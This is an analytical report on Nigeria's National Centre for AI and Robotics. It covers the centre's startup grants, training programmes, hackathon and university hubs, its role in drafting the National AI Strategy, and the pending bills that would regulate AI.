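| Towntalk | Giving communities information about local security |
| Trade Lenda | Assessing small businesses for credit |

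Each startup received 10 million naira, according to Nairametrics' *FG, Google unveil 10 Nigerian startups selected to receive N100 million* (2024), although under NCAIR's terms the grant was "up to" that amount. At TechCabal's exchange rate, this is about $6,800. If the startups shared the credits equally, each could have received up to $350,000 in credits, about fifty times the cash. The credits could save a young company a lot of money, but the company can spend them only with Google, which gains a customer if the company stays after the credits run out.

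There is little evidence of what the fund achieved. NCAIR's page on it has no figures for customers, jobs, revenue or credits used, and its April 2026 compilation only repeats the terms. Bunce won a pitching contest at the Africa Technology Expo in 2024, and Techeconomy picked BetaLife Health as one of ten AI startups to watch in 2025. Neither success can be traced to the fund, and Bunce may have won before the money arrived. Every applicant needed a live product to enter, so a winner having a working product today is also weak evidence of the fund's effect.

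Two of the ten, Lendsqr and Farmspeak, already had NAIRS grants. They may simply have been strong candidates both times, but the overlap means the two schemes reached fewer companies than their combined total.

The centre also helps startups find investors abroad, according to Wole Alao, a NITDA spokesman. In April 2025, NITDA took 12 startups to GITEX Africa, a technology fair in Marrakech. *GITEX Africa 2025* (Bouzaroita, 2025) described the trip enthusiastically but didn't report any resulting investment. NITDA also has a separate accelerator with Meta, which offers startups up to $25,000 each, nearly four times the AI Fund's cash grant, and six months of support after the training. NCAIR's compilation credits the accelerator to Meta and NITDA rather than to the centre.

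### Hack4Livestock

Hack4Livestock was a hackathon, a contest in which teams build or plan a product in a short time. It covered the use of AI and other digital tools in livestock farming, including animal health and the tracing of animals and meat. The contest's website is part of NCAIR's own, so the centre at least hosted it and most likely ran it.

NCAIR received 497 applications from 1,761 people and chose ten teams as finalists. This turnout shows real interest in a subject that attracts less attention than finance or health. NCAIR's compilation credits the finalists with "practical solutions" but doesn't name them, describe what they built, or identify the contest's funders or prizes. There is no evidence so far that any farmer uses a product from the contest.

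### Training by the centre and training by others

Although teaching was one of the centre's original purposes, there are no published attendance figures for courses at its FabLab and no surveys of what trainees did afterwards. NCAIR's compilation has 17 entries under "Skills and Training", none of which describes a course taught by the centre. The compilation is a selection and covers only the two years to April 2026, so smaller or older courses could be missing. But Ajala edited it and is unlikely to have left out a large programme of his own.

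The best-documented work with schools dates from August 2024. ITEdgeNews reported that NITDA and the Federal Capital Territory's Universal Basic Education Board, which oversees basic education in and around Abuja, had agreed to train students in AI, coding and robotics. ITEdgeNews filed the story under the centre's name, which suggests that the centre was involved, but the announcement names only NITDA and the board as partners. It doesn't say how many schools or students would take part, and because it came at the start of the programme, it doesn't show whether the lessons took place.

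The centre also wanted to set up communities of AI developers around the country, according to the survey *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024). The AI Collective is now a network of more than 2,000 Nigerian AI practitioners, but its funding comes mainly from Luminate, a philanthropic foundation.

Other organisations run the large training programmes. The biggest government scheme is the Ministry's 3MTT, which has trained more than 135,000 people through private companies and training providers. It teaches software engineering and cybersecurity as well as data science and AI, so not all of them are AI trainees.

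Some of 3MTT's reported results go beyond attendance. NCAIR says in its compilation that more than 3,000 trainees found paid internships through a programme funded by the European Union and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). It also says that 3MTT "linked over 15,000 graduates to job opportunities", but this figure is doubtful and was probably a target later reported as a result. Its cited sources are a post announcing the partnership and a newspaper article whose title says that the government "eyes" 15,000 jobs.

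Companies and charities account for most of the rest:

| Programme | Who ran or paid for it | People trained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI skills programme | Microsoft, with the federal government | 350,000 |
| AI Bootcamp | Data Science Nigeria, a non-profit | 32,000+ |
| DeepTech Ready | Google.org paid, Data Science Nigeria taught | 16,500+ |
| AI Developer Academy | Meta and Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Nigeria | 200+ |
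| Ogun State AI fellowship | Ogun State and the Bosun Tijani Foundation | 100 |

Microsoft's programme has issued over 43,000 certificates, about one for every eight people trained. A certificate shows that someone completed and passed the training, but not that they found work. The Ogun fellowship was far smaller and more intensive, lasting six months and paying a stipend. Some of its fellows later won 3MTT's national hackathon.

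### University hubs and the missing robots

On 8 June 2026 Tijani opened an AI and robotics hub at Obafemi Awolowo University in Ile-Ife, in the south-west. Its four laboratories, for AI, robotics, 3D printing and the Internet of Things, are meant mainly for students. P.M. News' *FG opens AI, robotics innovation hub at OAU* (2026) credits the hub to NITDA and the Renewed Hope Initiative, the First Lady's charity, and doesn't mention NCAIR. NCAIR has similar equipment in Wuye and may have advised on the hub, but on this evidence the hub is NITDA's work.

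The government's larger university projects also seem to run without the centre. The government is working with UNDP and the Tertiary Education Trust Fund, which finances public universities, to set up "UniPods" at six universities to turn research into products, with more than 30 billion naira of public money. It has also announced 12 billion naira, over fifty times the most that NAIRS could have paid out, for six research clusters that would involve up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers. NCAIR's compilation describes both projects but mentions no role for the centre in either.

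There is no well-documented robot from the centre. The 84-page compilation doesn't describe any robot or other device built there. Several NAIRS winners proposed hardware, such as the crop-spraying drones and the lung cancer sensor, but the 2023 list gives only their plans. Entrepreneurs may well have made undocumented prototypes in the FabLab, but the centre has not pointed to a design file, patent or test report that would confirm this.

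## The National AI Strategy and the centre's place in AI governance

The National AI Strategy is the government's plan for building, using and regulating AI from 2025 to 2029. It isn't a law, so companies don't have to follow it. The Ministry led the work, and NCAIR's head, Ajala, had a named role in it. The centre itself has a much smaller part in the strategy and in the bodies and bills that followed.

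### Drafting the strategy

The government first tried to write an AI policy in 2022. The OECD's database lists a call for contributions to a *National AI Policy*, and the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy dates that effort to 2022 in its draft of the strategy. The attempt seems to have produced no finished policy, because the draft lists a national AI policy framework as something Nigeria still had to develop.

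In August 2023 the Ministry published its white paper on recruiting AI researchers of Nigerian descent. From 15 to 18 April 2024 it held a workshop for about 120 experts, who worked in eight groups on international collaboration, infrastructure, adoption, ethics, policy, research, talent, and safety and regulation. The Ministry released the draft strategy in August 2024. Its conclusion explains how the goals of seven groups contributed to the strategy, but the safety and regulation group appears only in a chart.

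Consultation on the strategy continued until January 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry supplied by a national contact point. Ozibo's *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity* (2025) reported that Tijani announced the launch in Lagos on 15 April 2025. He did so at an event for the AI Collective, which helps carry out the strategy. The Ministry published the final text on 19 September as a "living document", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*.

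The strategy's text probably changed little after the draft. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) counts 34 initiatives in the final version, and the draft had 32. Nearly every web source in the later part of the final reference list has an access date of 13 June 2024, so the strategy, which runs to 2029, seems to rest largely on evidence from mid-2024 or earlier.

### The centre's part in the drafting

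Some lawyers give the centre a leading role. A law firm's article on Mondaq (2024) credits NCAIR and NITDA with co-creating the draft, with support from private bodies. Streamsowers & Köhn's *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026) also links the September 2025 strategy to the centre's work with NITDA. The firm's account deserves some weight because one of its lawyers contributed to the strategy.

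The official credits suggest a smaller role. In the draft, the Ministry thanks Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria, NITDA, the Nigerian Communications Commission and Galaxy Backbone, but not NCAIR. In the final version, the Ministry lists 151 contributors, counting Data Science Nigeria's founder, Olubayo Adekanmbi, twice. None is listed under the centre's name. Eight people on the list are from Data Science Nigeria, seven from the Chinese company Huawei, five each from Meta and Microsoft, four from Awarri and three from NITDA.

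After the list, the Ministry credits Tijani with "conceptualisation" and Ajala, as National Director of the centre, with "modelling". It doesn't explain "modelling", but the term probably means that Ajala designed the strategy's structure. The centre's main contribution was therefore most likely Ajala's own work, which he could equally have done as the minister's adviser. The centre hosts the final text on its website, which may be why others treat the centre as an author.

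### Five pillars and a very large target

The strategy has three goals: economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. It groups its initiatives under five "pillars". These are the main proposals in the draft, and the OECD's summary of the final version gives the same pillars:

| Pillar | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | National computing centres, tax breaks, and AI clusters that take less than half their power from the national grid |
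| Ecosystem | Startup accelerators, centres of excellence, a yearly conference, and incentives for foreign experts to work in Nigeria |
| Adoption | Plans for individual industries, data standards, AI training and a research fund |
| Responsible and ethical AI | An ethics expert group, ethical principles, and an ethics assessment for projects before deployment |
| Governance | An independent regulatory body, national AI principles and a risk management framework |

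The strategy's best-known target is to give AI skills to at least 70 percent of the workforce aged 16 to 35. In a country of more than 200 million people, that means training tens of millions. The strategy also aims to cut unemployment by five percentage points. By its own account, Nigeria spends about 0.2 percent of GDP on research and development, against a global average of 2.2 percent.

The draft strategy presents NCAIR as an existing achievement. It also lists the centre twice on a map of Nigerian AI organisations, once for research and once as an example of a public cloud, although the centre's computing power comes from Galaxy Backbone. None of the draft's 32 initiatives mentions the centre, though some, such as the accelerators and centres of excellence, overlap with its existing work. The government could carry out these initiatives through NCAIR or create new institutions that compete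 with it for money and staff.

### Ethics, regulation and risk

The AI Ethics Expert Group would bring together academics, companies, officials and civil society to guide the writing of ethical principles. The draft suggests principles such as inclusion, accountability, solidarity and "decoloniality". Developers would then put projects through an ethics assessment before deployment. In August 2026, Buza and Taha wrote that the government still planned to set up the group.

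The regulator would be an independent body that oversees the national AI principles, checks compliance and mediates disputes. The draft doesn't explain which law would create it, who would appoint its members or whether it could fine anyone.

The Ministry recommends the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital that wants to use an AI system to read X-rays makes someone responsible for the system (govern) and works out whom it could harm, such as patients unlike those in the training data (map). The hospital then tests the system on its own patients' X-rays (measure) and acts on the results, perhaps by having a radiologist check every negative reading (manage).

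The draft attributes six characteristics of trustworthy AI to NIST, including security, privacy and fairness. NIST lists seven. The draft leaves out "safe", which means that a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The omission is unfortunate in a chapter on risk, but it was probably an oversight, since the draft's own list of dangers includes an AI arms race and "existential risks". The draft also rates six threats to the strategy itself. Only public distrust caused by problems such as bias and privacy violations gets the top rating of "extreme".

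### Does the centre test AI models?

The "measure" step needs people who can test AI systems, and the centre would be an obvious place for them. Buza and Taha call it the government's designated body for AI research, capacity building and governance. In a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Nigeria and 27 other jurisdictions also committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that help people make biological or chemical weapons or that evade human oversight. Governments need staff who can test models or judge other people's tests to apply such thresholds.

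There is no sign that the centre does this work. Its April 2026 compilation describes safety and governance projects by several other organisations. AI Safety Nigeria runs a fellowship, workshops and reading groups, and Lagos State has a platform that helps organisations assess their own AI systems. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission also published a guide in November 2025 documenting the data protection impact assessment of nine early-stage AI innovators.

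The closest thing to a published safety test of N-ATLaS is Awarri's unexplained "bias/fairness" score. The centre's lack of GPUs doesn't fully explain the absence of published tests, because anyone can test a commercial model over the internet for a fee, and it is harder to find people who know what to test for.

The centre's clearest link to AI safety is Ajala's role in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of advanced AI and its risks led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ajala and Adekanmbi took part in its expert advisory process, so they most likely commented on drafts. Their participation gives Nigeria input into the review and the centre's head early knowledge of the research. But it doesn't show that the centre does safety research, and NCAIR's own compilation lists Ajala in this role as the minister's technical adviser.

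### The missing implementation plan

The draft's implementation plan consists of four headings with no text under them: governance and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and funding. The draft calls for national computing centres without specifying who should build them, by when or with what money. In July 2025, between the launch and the final publication, *How the Implementation of Nigeria's National AI Strategy Will Transform the Country's AI Landscape* (Okeke, 2025) criticised the lack of detailed timelines and funding mechanisms.

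It is unclear how far the final version fills these gaps. The OECD entry calls NITDA a key implementing body and reports that a monitoring mechanism exists and an evaluation will follow. It doesn't describe the mechanism or mention any task for NCAIR.

*State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* praised Nigeria's implementation but criticised its lack of committed financing, Balogun reported in BusinessDay. Google.org, Google's charity, has committed 3 billion naira to support the strategy through AI skills and online safety programmes. The money helps, but a donor can choose what to fund and when to stop, so it does not replace a government budget.

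Other critics focused on ethics. A group outside government wrote the Nigerian Ethical AI Framework, which a January 2026 newspaper report presented as a way to address gaps in the strategy. In its compilation, NCAIR links to that report and lists the framework among Nigeria's policy milestones, describing it as the country's first independent and comprehensive framework of its kind. The compilation doesn't mention the gaps or include a response to the criticism.

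Officials generally answer that the strategy was always meant to develop. In the compilation, Tijani calls it a "living framework" and accepts that the next stage needs "stronger execution". According to Tech and Biz, NITDA's Abdullahi told a workshop in Abuja that Nigeria was moving from policy to implementation, with guidelines and regulatory frameworks to come. These replies address the complaint about slow progress better than the one about money.

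### Reading the two-year totals

According to NCAIR's compilation, AI skills programmes have reached more than 700,000 people, investors have committed over $1.85 billion, and Nigeria has more than 120 active AI startups, 3.4 times as many as before. These are national totals, and the centre produced only a small part of them.

The details support only part of the first two totals. The training programmes with published attendance add up to about 536,000 people, including 350,000 from Microsoft's programme, and some people may have attended more than one course. The compilation's summary page also describes the people "reached" as "AI-trained", although 3MTT teaches other subjects too. Data centres account for more than $1.6 billion of the investment total, but only three have stated costs, which add up to $507 million. Data centres also serve banks, phone companies and ordinary websites,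 so "AI investment" overstates how much of the money is for AI.

The "two years" begin with the April 2024 workshop. When NCAIR published the compilation, the final strategy had been public for only seven months. Some of the listed work, including 3MTT and the NAIRS grants, started before the workshop, so the strategy can't have caused it.

In the compilation's preface, Adekanmbi writes that including an initiative is "not intended to suggest direct causality", and Tijani makes the same point in his message. They argue that a credible strategy gives people a shared direction and builds confidence. That is plausible, but these totals aren't enough to test it because nobody knows how much would have happened without the strategy.

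Nigeria's rise in the Government AI Readiness Index is better evidence because outsiders compile the index. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, ranked Nigeria 103rd in 2023 and 72nd in 2025, fourth in sub-Saharan Africa that year. However, the 2023 index gave countries credit for having a national AI strategy. If the 2025 edition did too, publishing the strategy could have raised Nigeria's rank before anyone carried it out. The rank also depends on how other countries score.

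Ajala, who edited the compilation, and Adekanmbi, who led its content, had a stake in the results, and Data Science Nigeria's own programmes feature prominently. Data Science Nigeria and Lagos Business School helped draft the strategy and now help run the AI Collective. The Policy Innovation Centre coordinates the Collective. Luminate gave $1.5 million for its launch, and the Ford Foundation has also supported it.

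Adekanmbi describes NCAIR as an "institutional anchor" that provides continuity and legitimacy, and says the Collective has a "coordination and execution role". In practice, the centre seems to provide official standing while the Collective does much of the organising. The Collective has trained journalists and lecturers, held a health webinar for 220 people and built a public online repository of Nigerian AI projects.

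### A regulator inside NITDA

In March 2026 Tijani said he expected to present the strategy to the National Assembly for final approval within one or two weeks, according to The Unknown Nigeria Blog's *Nigeria Moves To Formalise AI Governance With National Strategy* (2026). A blog is a weak source for this, and there is no sign that the Assembly has approved the strategy, which Buza and Taha still called non-binding in August. Approval would give it more political weight, but only an Act could impose legal duties on companies.

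The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would do that and make NITDA the AI regulator, but it has missed several deadlines. Senators introduced the bill in July 2024 and passed it at second reading on 8 July 2025, according to News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025). Radio Nigeria Kaduna's *Senate passes 4 bills to second reading, considers NCC budget, other reports* (2025) supports that account. In November 2025, the chairmen of the two committees in charge promised that both chambers would pass the bill within the week, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Set to Lead Africa in Digital Economy, E-Governance* (2025).

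In 2026, Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as 'historic opportunity'* described progress as slow and reported that the bill had completed only its first reading in the House of Representatives. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) gave another optimistic forecast on 9 July, but Buza and Taha still listed the bill as pending.

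Under the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), AI systems would have to be fair, explainable, safe and subject to human oversight. NITDA could sort them by level of risk, with the minister's approval. It could also demand audits and suspend activities that pose serious or imminent risks. The maximum penalty would be 10 million naira or 2 percent of a company's yearly revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The fine for a first offence under the 2007 Act is 200,000 naira.

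The bill would also require NITDA to set up regulatory sandboxes for AI with sector regulators. That would provide a legal basis for the trials Pantami promised in 2020. NITDA could use the centre's building and startup contacts to run the sandboxes, but the bill's AI chapter doesn't mention NCAIR.

The bill fits poorly with the strategy's promise of an independent regulator. NITDA would still take directives from the minister, who also promotes Nigerian AI. The bill's duties would also cover public institutions that make AI systems available in Nigeria, including the centre, which publishes N-ATLaS, so NITDA would have to regulate its own unit. NITDA is a practical choice in that it already exists and has some relevant experience. Since February 2025, for example, federal institutions have needed its approval to buy AI-enabled IT systems worth 10 million naira or more. But a separate regulator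 could judge N-ATLaS more credibly.

Other bills would create a separate regulator. A Senate bill from February 2025 proposes a National AI Commission, and a House bill proposes a National AI Regulatory Authority. The House bill combines four earlier proposals, including one for a National Institute for AI and Robotics Studies. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* reported that lawmakers had consolidated the AI bills introduced between 2021 and 2024 for second reading. A separate regulator would leave the centre free to promote AI without the conflict of interest. A new institute for AI and robotics would threaten the centre more directly, because it could duplicate much of the centre's work and, unlike the centre, would have its own legal basis.

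### The AI Trust and the AI Scaling Hub

In February 2025 the government set up the National AI Trust, one of two newer initiatives that have taken on work the centre might have done. The Trust is meant to raise money for AI, oversee its development and guide investment. Its members are ten AI experts and the two ministers responsible for communications and for science. The heads of NCAIR and NITDA have no seats by right, although either could presumably serve as one of the experts. NCAIR's entry on the Trust describes its purpose but no budget, meetings or decisions, so it is hard to tell how active the Trust has been.

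Lagos Business School runs the AI Scaling Hub, which the government and the Gates Foundation unveiled with a $7.5 million fund. The fund is meant to help promising Nigerian AI projects move from trials to wide use through grants, technical support and mentoring. At TechCabal's exchange rate, it is about 110 times the cash that NCAIR and Google offered startups through the AI Fund.
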